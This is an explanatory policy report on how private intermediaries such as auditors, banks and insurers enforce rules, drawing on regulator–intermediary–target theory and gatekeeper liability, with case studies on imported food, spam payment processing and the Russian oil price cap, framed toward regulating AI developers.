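# When private intermediaries enforce rules well: regulator–intermediary–target theory and its application to AI

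## The three-party model of regulation

Regulator–intermediary–target theory describes regulation that works through third parties. Governments and private standard-setting bodies often lack the staff, knowledge or access to watch everyone their rules cover, so they rely on organisations that already deal with those people and firms, such as auditors, certifiers, banks and campaign groups. Political scientists set out the theory in 2017. About thirty years earlier, law and economics scholars began studying gatekeepers, third parties that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, and when the law should punish them for failing to refuse.

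Both bodies of work are relevant to artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models rent computing power, buy insurance and raise money from investors. A government might enlist the cloud providers, insurers or investors to enforce safety rules. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what makes any private enforcer do its job.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

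Most writing on regulation assumes two parties, a rule-maker and a rule-taker. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party between them. The regulator (R) makes the rule, and the target (T) is the firm or person whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. The intermediary (I) is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The two-party model, R → T, therefore becomes R → I → T.

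The definition is deliberately broad. A regulator can be a private body such as the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets standards for fisheries that bind only those who choose to join. An intermediary can be a state, as when one state presses others to comply with a UN Security Council mandate. The model excludes banks, brokers and matchmakers that only bring parties together where no regulation is at stake. The article opened a 2017 special volume of The ANNALS, a social science journal. Other contributors to the volume applied the model to food safety, credit rating, medicines and medical devices, and labour standards.

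Economists already studied delegated work with the principal–agent model, in which a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from its own and tries to keep the agent in line. Abbott and colleagues object that this model covers only half of the arrangement, because it focuses on whether the agent obeys the principal and assumes that an obedient agent can manage the target. The three-party model assumes neither the intermediary's obedience to the regulator nor its influence over the target. An auditor may be entirely loyal to the regulator and still fail, because the factory keeps two sets of books or because nobody there cares what the auditor thinks.

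### From rule to sanction: imported food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes rules for food that foreign plants produce for American consumers, but it has a limited number of inspectors to send to those plants. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 allows it to use private auditors as well. *Enactment of the Food Safety Modernization Act* (2017) traces how the statute copied and relied on the food industry's existing systems of private standards and third-party audits, with some modifications.

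A foreign cannery that wants to sell in the United States is one example of a target. The regulator is the FDA, and the intermediary is a certification body, a private firm of auditors. An independent accreditation body must approve the firm as competent before it can take part in the scheme. The auditors inspect the cannery and issue a certificate for the plant or its food only if they find that it meets the requirements.

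*The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes two uses for the certificate. An importer can use it to qualify for a voluntary programme that gives its shipments faster review and entry. The FDA can also, in specific circumstances, require a risky food to arrive with a certificate from an accredited body. If the auditor refuses to sign, a cannery's food loses the faster entry but can still go through the ordinary process, unless the FDA requires a certificate, in which case it cannot lawfully enter. The auditor does not impose fines or seize food, and the force of its refusal comes from the consequences the FDA has attached to the certificate.

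### Why regulators use intermediaries

A regulator brings in a third party because that party has something the regulator lacks, or can supply something better or more cheaply than the regulator can. Abbott and colleagues group these advantages into four capacities.

Operational capacity is the ability to deliver services in the field and to advise, monitor and sometimes discipline targets. Access is an important part of this, because an intermediary that already works with a target can often get in where an official cannot. Expertise is specialised knowledge of the rules and of the regulated business, including its accounts, production methods and local conditions. Independence may mean independence from the target, without which a monitor's findings are not credible, or independence from the regulator, which matters when the intermediary has to judge the rule's effects or settle disputes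 about its meaning. Independence is a matter of degree, since an organisation can be independent on paper and still rely on the target for its income or even its appointment. Legitimacy is acceptance of the intermediary by targets, the public or the people the rule protects, and it may exceed the regulator's own.

None of these capacities is fixed for an organisation. An auditor who knows canning well may know nothing useful about dairies, and an organisation that one regulator finds independent may be too close to another. A regulator can also borrow these capacities only if they already exist somewhere. If they do not, it can sometimes build an intermediary, as the UN Environment Programme did when it helped create the Global Reporting Initiative, an organisation of many interested parties that writes voluntary reporting standards for companies.

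### What intermediaries do

The model begins after a regulator has adopted a rule, and much of the work that follows is implementation. Targets must carry out the rule themselves, but someone has to turn its general language into instructions that a particular firm can follow. Intermediaries write guides, train staff, give technical help and compare the costs of different ways to comply. Abbott and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that regulators use intermediaries more for this purpose when a rule is broad or ambiguous, or when it covers very different kinds of firm.

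Intermediaries can monitor by "police patrol", in which they inspect routinely, or by "fire alarm", in which they respond when an outsider reports trouble. They have fewer enforcement tools than a state, but a certifier can publish a failure or withdraw the right to use a label, and the resulting commercial damage can pressure companies to comply with a nominally voluntary standard.

One organisation often does several of these jobs. Fairtrade International, which sets standards for goods from producers in poorer countries, uses a separate organisation, FLOCERT, to audit producers. FLOCERT also interprets the standards, advises on how to meet them, resolves disputes over labels and reports back to Fairtrade on how the rules are working. Combining the jobs saves effort, but it also means that the body that advises a producer on compliance later judges whether the producer complied.

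Abbott and colleagues call this reporting back the dynamic form of the model. A target can complain to the regulator directly (R–I–T–R) or through the intermediary (R–I–T–I–R). The intermediary can filter out special pleading and make a justified complaint more credible, since a neutral inspector who reports that a requirement is unworkable is more believable than the firm that has to meet it. It can also slip in a complaint of its own. Each round of feedback may change the rule, so an intermediary that began by applying a rule can end up helping to write it.

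### From contract to tacit reliance

The links between the three parties range from formal to barely visible. Contracts are at the formal end. Fairtrade, for example, engages FLOCERT under a contract. In other schemes, the regulator requires the target to contract with an outside auditor.

Further along is orchestration, in which a regulator enlists and supports independent organisations without commanding them. At the far end, the regulator has no arrangement with the third party. A regulator that lacks the means to monitor its targets may adopt a rule because it knows campaign groups will monitor them anyway. Or it may require companies to publish certain facts and leave activists to use them. Abbott and colleagues count this tacit reliance as intermediation too, provided the regulator designs the rule with the third party's reaction in mind.

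The form of the link between regulator and intermediary affects how much power each has. Even an intermediary with its own standing usually gains from official recognition, as credit rating agencies did when governments wrote their ratings into banking rules. The regulator can in principle withdraw that recognition, which gives it some control. A regulator that relies on a campaign group's voluntary monitoring lacks this control and has no grounds for complaint if the group loses interest.

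### Chains of intermediaries

Someone has to check the auditors. In the food scheme, accreditation bodies do this. The FDA oversees the accreditor, the accreditor oversees the auditor, and the auditor checks the cannery. Such chains are common in both public and private regulation. But if auditors need oversight because they may be careless or have conflicts of interest, accreditors need it for the same reason, and so does whoever oversees them. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge this risk of infinite regress.

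*The Taming of the Stew* (Lytton, 2017), a case study of food safety, gives some reason to think that the regress can stop early. It finds that additional intermediaries can reduce the conflicts of interest between rule-makers and the intermediaries they first relied on, without reproducing those conflicts one level up. A plausible reason is that the accreditor does not compete for the cannery's business, but it may well compete for the auditors' business. Evidence from a single field also cannot show that added layers help in general.

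Chains can also extend beyond the first target. A supermarket that must meet a standard may require its suppliers to meet it too, so the suppliers become targets and may need their own certificates. The parties' roles can also overlap. Certifiers are members of the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that sets forestry standards, so they help shape the rules they later apply. An industry association may act as an intermediary or a regulator for its member firms.

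### Four forms of capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the agency that oversees it. With three parties, more kinds of capture are possible. Abbott and colleagues define capture as one regulatory actor dominating another so that the dominated actor loses its autonomy in its regulatory work, and they discuss four forms.

In the classical form of regulatory capture, the regulator serves the firms it oversees, the targets, instead of the public interest. Intermediaries can make this harder because they can watch both the regulator and the target and expose misconduct by either. They are most likely to do so when they care about the rule's purpose for its own sake, as the people the rule protects generally do.

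**Capture of the intermediary by the target** lets a firm influence regulation through the third party. A firm may pressure its auditor to interpret the rules generously, or to recommend changes to the regulator that suit the firm. Firms also set up friendly intermediaries, such as trade or professional associations, which respond to the regulator just enough to prevent stricter rules. The risk of capture is greater when the target chooses and pays the intermediary, as suppliers do in much of private food auditing. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) examines this conflict of interest.

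How intermediaries are arranged matters more than how many there are. When certifiers compete and a firm needs a certificate from only one, adding certifiers can weaken the scheme, because the firm has to win over only the most pliable of them. Adding a second check that every firm must pass tends to strengthen a scheme. For example, a firm that must satisfy both a certifier and a regulator, who also monitor each other, has to win over both.

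Intermediaries know more than the regulator about how a rule works in practice, and a regulator that depends on their advice may end up following it. That advice may be self-interested. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies may press for rules that create demand for their services. Inspection firms prefer auditing documents to auditing in the field, because paper checks are cheaper and easier to perform consistently, so they urge regulators to write requirements that can be checked on paper. Even if every party acts in good faith, the rule may gradually do less to prevent the harm it was meant to address.

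A regulator's domination of an intermediary can be beneficial. The intermediary has its own goals, and a regulator with strong control can stop it from straying from the rule's purpose or falling under the influence of a powerful target. In the food example, the FDA would be using this control well if it removed a lax auditor.

Tight control by the regulator can also destroy what made the intermediary useful. Part of an intermediary's job is to give assurance to both sides, and targets cooperate partly because they believe it will follow professional norms and treat them neutrally. If they come to see it as the regulator's instrument, they may resist or evade the rule, and capable organisations may refuse to serve as intermediaries. A regulator may even appoint an intermediary it can easily control, to create an appearance of action while neglecting its own duties. Tight control therefore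 does little harm when the regulator mainly needs extra capacity, but it can defeat the purpose of using an intermediary when the regulator needs an independent judgment that others will trust.

### What the model leaves open

The three-party model helps classify regulatory arrangements and identify where they may go wrong, but it does not by itself predict which will work. Two schemes can each have a public regulator, accredited private auditors and commercial targets, yet one can catch violations while the other produces only paperwork.

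*Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017), the volume's closing article, draws lessons for policy. It argues that intermediaries pursue diverse goals, that it matters how they are selected and by whom, and that good design can reduce the resulting problems. These lessons indicate what to examine, but the article gives no thresholds for them. It presents the model as a baseline for more complicated analysis, richer than the principal–agent model but still much simpler than the world.

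### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The conditions for success have to be found in older legal literature. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Such liability turns a wrongdoer's associates and business contacts into "de facto cops on the beat", whose policing costs money and is subject to error.

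Kraakman defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Gatekeepers are a narrower category than intermediaries. A campaign group that photographs illegal logging is an intermediary but not a gatekeeper, because the loggers never needed its cooperation. An auditor is both when a company must have the auditor's signature before it can sell shares.

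Later writers have used the word "gatekeeper" in different ways. *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2005) contrasts Kraakman's broad notion, which covers anyone who can refuse a product or service that a wrongdoer needs, with a narrower one associated with the legal scholar John Coffee. In the narrower sense, gatekeepers are reputational intermediaries that verify or vouch for others. The broad notion is the one that matters for companies that rent out computing power, because it includes suppliers that have never vouched for anybody.

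Kraakman sets four conditions for gatekeeper liability to succeed. One is that direct penalties on wrongdoers deter too little misconduct, since otherwise there is no reason to involve anyone else. Direct penalties fall short when wrongdoers cannot pay, when they discount the risk, or when catching them costs the state too much.

Another is that **private incentives to intervene are inadequate**. Some scholars doubt that this holds for auditors or investment banks, which depend on their reputations. Gerner-Beuerle (2009), in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*, reconstructs their argument. If a bank sells a poor company's shares as good ones, its investors lose money and demand a discount the next time, so the bank must charge its clients lower fees. On this view, the market already punishes carelessness, and legal liability only raises the cost of capital.

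Gerner-Beuerle argues that reputation keeps intermediaries careful only if their market is competitive and transparent enough for customers to tell careful intermediaries from careless ones. The audit market lacks that competition. In 2002 the four largest firms audited 78 per cent of public companies in the United States, and 97 per cent of those with sales above $250 million. A large company that distrusts one of the four has only three others to turn to, and newcomers face high costs of entry. This concentration removes much of the reason to assume that reputation alone kept auditors careful, though it does not prove that they were careless.

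A further condition is that **the gatekeeper can stop the misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has**. Refusal doesn't prevent misconduct if the wrongdoer can go to a competitor instead. Kraakman also requires that the gatekeeper be willing to refuse reliably, against the wrongdoer's wishes.

The last condition is that **legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost**. This is harder than it looks, because the law often cannot tell what a gatekeeper knew. Ganuza and Gómez work through the problem with a small model. An auditor chooses how much effort *x* to spend on checking a client, at a cost that climbs ever more steeply. With probability α the client is honest, and checking achieves nothing. With probability 1 − α the client is corrupt, and more checking means smaller losses for investors. If the auditor can see that the client is honest, the right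 effort is zero. If it can see that the client is corrupt, it should keep checking until another unit of effort costs as much as the loss it averts. If it can see neither, it should weigh the averted loss by the chance of corruption:

(1 − α) × (loss averted by one more unit of effort) = (cost of one more unit of effort)

If nine in ten clients are honest, an auditor's effort prevents, on average, only a tenth of the loss it would prevent at a corrupt firm, so the right amount of checking is lower than if every client were corrupt.

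Suppose the law sets a strict standard for auditors who saw evidence of corruption and a moderate one for those who saw none. After a scandal, a court can establish that the client was corrupt and how much checking the auditor did, but not whether the auditor saw the evidence. An auditor who saw it can therefore plead ignorance and face the moderate standard. Ganuza and Gómez conclude that the law may do well enough with a general standard of care that ignores what the auditor observed, provided that courts or regulators set it at the right level and take account of false pleas of ignorance. They infer that the line between knowing violation and negligence, which matters so much in other areas of law, should not be central here. Their model takes the client's honesty as given, so it does not show how much fraud better auditing would deter.

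Scholars recognise further weaknesses of liability in practice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists several: gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and large transactions involve several gatekeepers whose actions affect one another.

### Leverage, visibility, incentive and supervision

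Put together, the two literatures suggest four things to ask of any private enforcer.

- **Leverage** is how much a target loses if the intermediary refuses it, given the alternatives.
- **Visibility** is how well the intermediary can tell compliance from violation at reasonable cost.
- **Incentive** is whether the intermediary gains more from enforcing the rule than from letting violations pass.
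- **Supervision** is the set of checks on the intermediary itself, by a state or another body able to punish or replace it.

The four factors of leverage, visibility, incentive and supervision are a synthesis, and neither Kraakman nor Abbott and colleagues set them out in this form. Leverage restates Kraakman's concern with the wrongdoer's alternatives. Visibility and incentive split his question of whether law can induce detection at reasonable cost, since an intermediary may have the will to find violations without the ability, or the reverse. Supervision comes mostly from the three-party model, which includes accreditors and several kinds of capture. Kraakman's requirement that direct penalties fall short has no counterpart among the four because it concerns whether a private enforcer is needed, not how well one will perform.

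Kraakman considers an intermediary's motives before the law steps in, and sees a case for liability where they are weak. This report's incentive condition instead concerns the intermediary's motives after fees, reputation and legal penalties have had their effect, and requires those motives to be strong.

The food auditor shows why it helps to consider the four separately. When the FDA makes a certificate compulsory for a risky food, the auditor has about as much leverage over the cannery as a private firm can have. But the requirement doesn't make the auditor better at spotting a contaminated production line, and it may worsen the incentive problem, because a cannery that could lose the whole American market has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

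## What an intermediary can withhold, and how targets go around it

An intermediary gains leverage over a target by attaching a condition to something the target needs, such as a certificate, a bank account or an insurance policy. The target can meet the condition, get the service some other way, or give up the activity that required it. An auditor's power over a cannery therefore depends on how hard it is for the cannery to find a more lenient auditor.

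### The bypass condition

A target will go elsewhere when that costs less than complying. A higher price is only part of the cost of bypass. The substitute may be worse and take weeks to arrange, and the new supplier may later cut the target off too. A target therefore bypasses the intermediary when

extra price + lost quality + cost of delay + (chance of another cut-off × loss it would cause) < cost of complying

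If bypass and compliance both cost more than the activity is worth, the target gives it up.

Suppose a merchant earns $10 million a year from a line of business, and its bank sets a condition that would cost $3 million to meet. Another bank will take the merchant without the condition, but it charges $1 million more, its poorer service costs $500,000 in sales, and switching costs another $500,000. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the new bank will also close the account, at a loss of $4 million, that risk adds an expected $800,000. Bypassing the first bank then costs $2.8 million, so the merchant leaves. If the chance of closure rises to 30 per cent, bypassing it costs $3.2 million, so the merchant complies. The first bank has gained leverage without changing anything itself, because the alternative has become less reliable.

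Kraakman requires that a gatekeeper be able to stop misconduct whatever the wrongdoer's alternatives. This is the extreme case, in which bypass costs more than the misconduct is worth. A target that can comply only by giving up its trade, such as a seller of counterfeit watches facing a bank's ban on counterfeits, will pay up to the full value of that trade to get around the ban.

### One willing supplier

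Most services have several suppliers, and a target may need only one of them. Suppose that each of *n* suppliers refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is *q*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one sells is

1 − *q*ⁿ

If each supplier is 95 per cent likely to refuse, a target that can approach three of them has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a seller. With ten suppliers the chance is 40 per cent, and with fourteen it is better than even. Each of ten suppliers would have to be about 99 per cent likely to refuse to keep the target's chance at 10 per cent, so concentration among cloud firms matters to anyone who wants them to enforce AI rules.

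Real suppliers do not decide independently. If one regulator threatens them all with the same fine, they will tend to refuse together. In the extreme case where they always make the same choice, the chance of a sale stays at 5 per cent however many suppliers there are. Suppliers could also agree to refuse together, within the limits that antitrust law sets. But a shared reason to refuse can disappear for all of them at once, as when the regulator stops issuing fines.

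Competition can weaken enforcement more than the formula suggests. Each refusal sends more customers to the suppliers that still sell and lets them charge more, so the last supplier to refuse faces a greater temptation to sell than the first. The number of suppliers can also grow, because high fees attract new ones and a rich target can set up its own. The formula also assumes that one seller is enough. That is true of a certificate, but a country that exports millions of barrels of oil a day needs hundreds of ships, so finding one willing shipowner helps it very little.

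### The scarce link in the spam trade

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues measured these alternatives for one illicit business. Around 2010, much junk email advertised unlicensed medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. The senders usually worked on commission for an affiliate programme, which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. To identify the supplier that these programmes would find hardest to replace, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from junk mail over three months, traced the companies that supported the shops, and placed more than 100 orders.

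Domain names and web hosting were easy to replace, although several links in the chain looked concentrated. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names, but roughly 900 accredited registrars were in business, and a programme that lost a name could buy another for under a dollar. Thousands of companies offered web hosting, and some of those that resisted complaints charged as little as $30 a month.

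Bank accounts were much harder to replace. To accept cards, a shop needs an acquiring bank, which receives the customer's money through a network such as Visa. The researchers obtained payment records for 76 orders, which 13 banks had handled. Three banks served over 95 per cent of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. This figure assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, as they did in the test orders with two exceptions. Thousands of other banks existed, but few would knowingly accept such risky merchants, and a new account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers found no middleman specialising in these accounts who would open one in less than five days.

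That finding described the market before anyone had put much pressure on it. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much of their mail did not directly sell anything.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Soon afterwards, in June 2011, Visa tightened its rules, raising fines and requiring banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners, payment companies and the White House's intellectual property coordinator had also negotiated a faster complaints process. A brand owner buys a counterfeit from a website, uses the payment record to identify the seller's bank, and complains to the card network. The network then tells the bank to act or face fines and, ultimately, the loss of its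 card business. In the three-party model, the card network is the regulator, the bank is the intermediary and the affiliate programme is the target, with the brand owner's complaint acting as the fire alarm.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) placed test orders with 40 programmes over more than two years, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. When a seller's account was no longer in use, they checked what happened to the next order placed with the same programme.

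| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No later order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints were very effective at closing accounts, nearly always within 30 days, but much less effective at closing businesses. Most pharmacy programmes moved to another bank, and they were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than after losing an account for some other reason. The numbers are small, and the researchers could not assign complaints at random. Still, many more than three banks were willing to take this business. Over the period, 25 banks processed orders, not counting five that programmes seem only to have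 tried out. When a Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts of this kind in February 2011, the trade shifted to other banks in Latvia, Georgia and Mauritius, and later to China.

Changing banks was expensive, however. Banks commonly hold back 10 per cent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a programme that loses its account will probably lose this money too, which in many cases came to more than $1 million. A programme also loses sales while it looks for a new bank.

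Sellers of pirated software fared worse. In November 2011 a large software company began to complain about every programme that sold copies of its products, and then about each new account they opened. Savage (2013), a set of slides from a talk by one of the researchers, identifies the company as Microsoft and reports that 90 per cent of the programmes folded and that new ones soon shut down. The complaints were probably not the only cause, because one of the trade's main banks got into trouble in an unrelated Baltic banking crisis at about the same time. But that crisis does not explain why the programmes failed to settle at other banks. McCoy and colleagues credit the campaign's persistence. Any bank that accepted such a client could expect a complaint almost at once. This brought the chance of another cut-off, in the bypass condition, close to one, and even banks that specialised in risky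 business had no reason to take such clients.

### How the surviving sellers adapted

Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to pirate other brands. Only a brand's owner had standing to complain about counterfeits of it, and the other owners had not organised to do so. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with generic sildenafil, hoping to avoid trademark complaints, but customers were less likely to recognise the name, so the switch reduced sales.

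Other sellers kept using the card networks but hid what they were selling. Card networks assign each merchant a code for its type of business, and in 2010 close to 90 per cent of the pharmacy orders carried the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for closer scrutiny, false codes such as "cosmetics" and "grocery stores" became more common, reaching nearly 70 per cent of orders in the last two months of the study.

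They also tried to screen out investigators. Some telephoned new customers, and others demanded identity documents or a prescription before taking payment. These checks also drove away real customers, and one affiliate reported that only about a tenth of orders were going through. In a later talk, the lead researcher reported that rogue payment processors had built systems to filter out test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators (McCoy 2016).

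A few programmes turned to money transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin. By all accounts this did not work for the software sellers, whose customers wanted to pay by card. That evidence dates from 2012, when few shoppers owned cryptocurrency, and may not apply to a similar trade today.

### The price cap on Russian oil

Western governments tried to use shipping services in much the same way against Russia, a target with far more money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they stopped importing most of its oil but feared that prices would spike if it were kept off the world market. MIT CEEPR, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's energy policy research centre, recounts that the United States proposed a price cap instead, which took effect in December 2022. Western companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Oil sold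 without Western services was exempt.

The plan relied on Western dominance of marine insurance. The International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of mutual insurers based mainly in London, covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liabilities such as oil spills. Ports and canals commonly require this cover, so a tanker without it has trouble trading.

An insurer does not usually see what a cargo sold for. The rules therefore divided companies by how close they were to the sale. Oil traders had the price in their own contracts and had to keep records of it. Insurers and shipowners could rely on an attestation, a signed statement from the customer that the price was within the cap. A company that accepted a false attestation in good faith was generally safe from punishment. This spared insurers a check they could not easily make, but it also meant that a customer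 could lie about the price without any other company being at fault.

A cap of $60 a barrel left Russia good reason to comply. According to FREE Policy Briefs, a research series on Eastern European economies, Russia's production cost is $5 to $15 a barrel, so sales at the cap were still very profitable. Before the cap began, Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro (2022) modelled a forced discount in *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* and found that it would hurt Russia more, and importers less, than a limit on quantities. They warned that Russia might refuse to export at the lower price.

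Russia found a way to export oil at prices above the cap. When the world price was $80, a barrel sold outside the cap could bring in up to $20 more than one sold within it. On a cargo of 700,000 barrels, that is up to $14 million before the cost of the substitute ship and insurance, enough that an old tanker could soon pay for itself.

### The growth of the shadow fleet

At first the price cap seemed to work. FREE Policy Briefs cites several studies that found large discounts on Russian oil while export volumes held steady, though the European Union's import embargo, which began at the same time, also contributed. The effect then faded because some cargoes sold above the cap travelled on fraudulent paperwork, and because Russia assembled a shadow fleet of tankers that carry its oil without Western insurance or other services. Brookings' *Increase pressure or silently acquiesce* describes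 the tankers' ownership as murky.

By October 2026 this fleet carried most of the trade. KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, counts 184 shadow tankers among the 285 that moved Russian oil that month in its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). The shadow tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea. Of the 184, 93 per cent were more than 15 years old, and 42 per cent had Russian insurance. An old ship with doubtful insurance provides a worse service than the one it replaces, but much of the added risk falls on the coasts it passes, so the exporter has little reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to bypass the intermediary.

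In *The Dynamics of Evasion*, Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes (2025) model a shadow fleet that grows over time. All the sanctions they examined reduce Russia's profits, but tightening the cap and enforcing it more strictly makes the reduction smaller. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they estimate that lowering the cap below $60 would benefit Russia unless other countries produced more oil, and that a cap below $34 would amount to a ban. The reason may be that when a low cap keeps some Russian oil off the market and other producers don't replace it, the world price rises and Russia earns more on every barrel its own fleet carries. These results come from a model and depend on how quickly Russia can add ships, but the bypass condition also implies that harsher terms increase the reward for finding another supplier.

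### The cap in 2026

The European Union has nonetheless lowered its cap. The cap on crude stands at $44.10 a barrel, and the EU has frozen it there until July 2027, according to White & Case's client alert *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026) reported that an automatic adjustment could otherwise have raised it to as much as $58. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) says the aim is to prevent Russia from profiting from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

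Evidence on the cap's effect conflicts. An unnamed European source told Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that the cap was highly effective, citing a 30 per cent fall in Russian revenues in 2025 and a further 10 per cent in early 2026. But revenues also fall when world prices do, and the source did not separate the cap's effect from that of prices. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, reports that Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude that October, the most in any month since the data began in January 2022. Russia might have earned still more without the cap, so this record does not prove the cap useless either.

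Wickenden also calculates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenues by a quarter that month. That is hard to reconcile with the model by Cardoso and colleagues, in which a cap that low amounts to a ban. The estimate holds only if Russia kept selling at $30, and it could use the shadow fleet instead.

The reach of Western companies has shrunk. In October 2026, tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil. Some of that oil may also have been sold above the price cap with the help of false attestations.

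Governments have tried to make the shadow fleet itself unreliable by sanctioning individual ships. In July 2026 the EU added 41 vessels to the 632 already on its list, which barred them from its ports and from European services. Yet by Wickenden's count, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in October. A ship that already does without European services loses little when Europe refuses them. Governments can still put pressure on smaller flag states, but Russia has begun to register tankers under its own flag. Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil in October 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. The campaign against pirated software worked because each new bank still depended on Visa, whereas a tanker with a Russian flag and Russian insurance doesn't depend on any Western company that could act on a complaint.

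The policies of the governments behind the cap have also diverged. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) describes a legal basis for banning all maritime services for Russian oil, but member states left the starting date open so that they could coordinate with the G7. Kharon, a sanctions data company, noted that the United States had extended a suspension of its sanctions on Russian oil during its war with Iran. A full ban would remove the Western services that some Russian cargoes still use, but it would not directly affect the ships that have already stopped using them.

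### Refusal without a hearing

Where refusal works, it also stops people who have done nothing wrong. In *Chokepoints* (2016), Natasha Tusikov criticizes how large internet and payment companies act as regulators for trademark and copyright owners, under informal agreements that governments tacitly support. She argues that this arrangement lacks due process because a company can cut off a seller's income without a court finding that the seller broke the law, and that broad rules block lawful business along with unlawful.

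The spam cases support part of this. Savage told Krebs on Security, a news site, that a payment complaint "doesn't require a judge", and he meant it as an advantage. Levchenko and colleagues went further and proposed a financial blacklist, under which American banks would decline certain categories of online card payments to any foreign bank known to serve spammers. This would also block payments to an honest pharmacy that used the same bank. Discover's *How to stop spammers* raised civil liberties concerns about this idea, and the researchers acknowledged that the sales might be legal in the countries where the banks operated. After Visa's new rules, brokers reported that accounts for online pharmacies had become extremely hard to get. Neither study counted how many lawful pharmacies lost access as a result.

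Defenders of the practice can answer that a complaint about counterfeits rests on good evidence, because the brand owner has bought the product and knows whom it has authorised to sell it. American banks already refused certain online gambling payments in a similar way. A court order for each account would also usually arrive too late, because a programme can open a new one within days or weeks.

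This is a good defence of acting before a hearing, but it does not justify having no hearing. A card network could close an account at once, give its reasons, and let an independent reviewer restore the account and the withheld money within a few weeks. That would weaken deterrence only slightly, since a counterfeiter would be unlikely to win the appeal. The defence is weaker where the law is in dispute, as with generic medicines or herbal products, because a test purchase shows what the seller sold but does not settle whether the sale was illegal. Mistakes also do the most harm where the intermediary has the most leverage. A shop may have to close if the whole card network wrongly excludes it, whereas it could try another bank if only one had turned it away.

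## Intermediaries chosen and paid by those they check

A certifier with a lot of leverage over a target may still choose not to use it. Canneries, listed companies and AI developers often choose and pay the firms that check them, which can bias those firms' judgment in the target's favor, a problem called client capture. This can happen without a bribe if the auditor expects an unhappy client to hire someone else next year.

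### When an honest report pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client is breaking the rules. If it tells the truth, the client leaves and the auditor loses future fees worth F. If it shades the report, it keeps the client, but there is a chance p that someone will discover the false report. The auditor would then suffer a sanction S, such as a fine, and lose other business worth V. An auditor that cares only about money reports truthfully when

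p(S + V) > F

Suppose the client's future fees are worth $500,000 to the auditor, and discovery of a false report would cost the auditor $10 million in sanctions and lost business. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, a false report costs $200,000 on average, so the auditor does better by filing one. At 20 per cent the average cost is $2 million, and the auditor does better by reporting truthfully. The break-even point is 5 per cent.

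A regulator can raise p with inspections and S with heavier fines, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Heavier penalties can also backfire. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, model certifiers who sometimes make honest mistakes. In their model, when clients need a certificate whatever it costs, making certifiers more liable reduces outsiders' trust, while making clients liable for their own false statements increases it.

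The other approach is to reduce F, which is large when the client is big and can easily find a more lenient auditor. If a regulator assigns auditors so that their reports don't affect who hires them next, F drops out of the condition. Any real chance of punishment is then enough to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting.

Even when the auditor is assigned, the client can still offer a bribe B, and the auditor can still save the cost C of a proper inspection by inventing the results. An assigned auditor therefore does honest work only if p(S + V) > B + C. With the 2 per cent chance of discovery in the example above, a bribe of just over $200,000 would still buy a false report, and almost any bribe would be enough if nobody ever checked the auditor.

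### Secret deals between supervisor and agent

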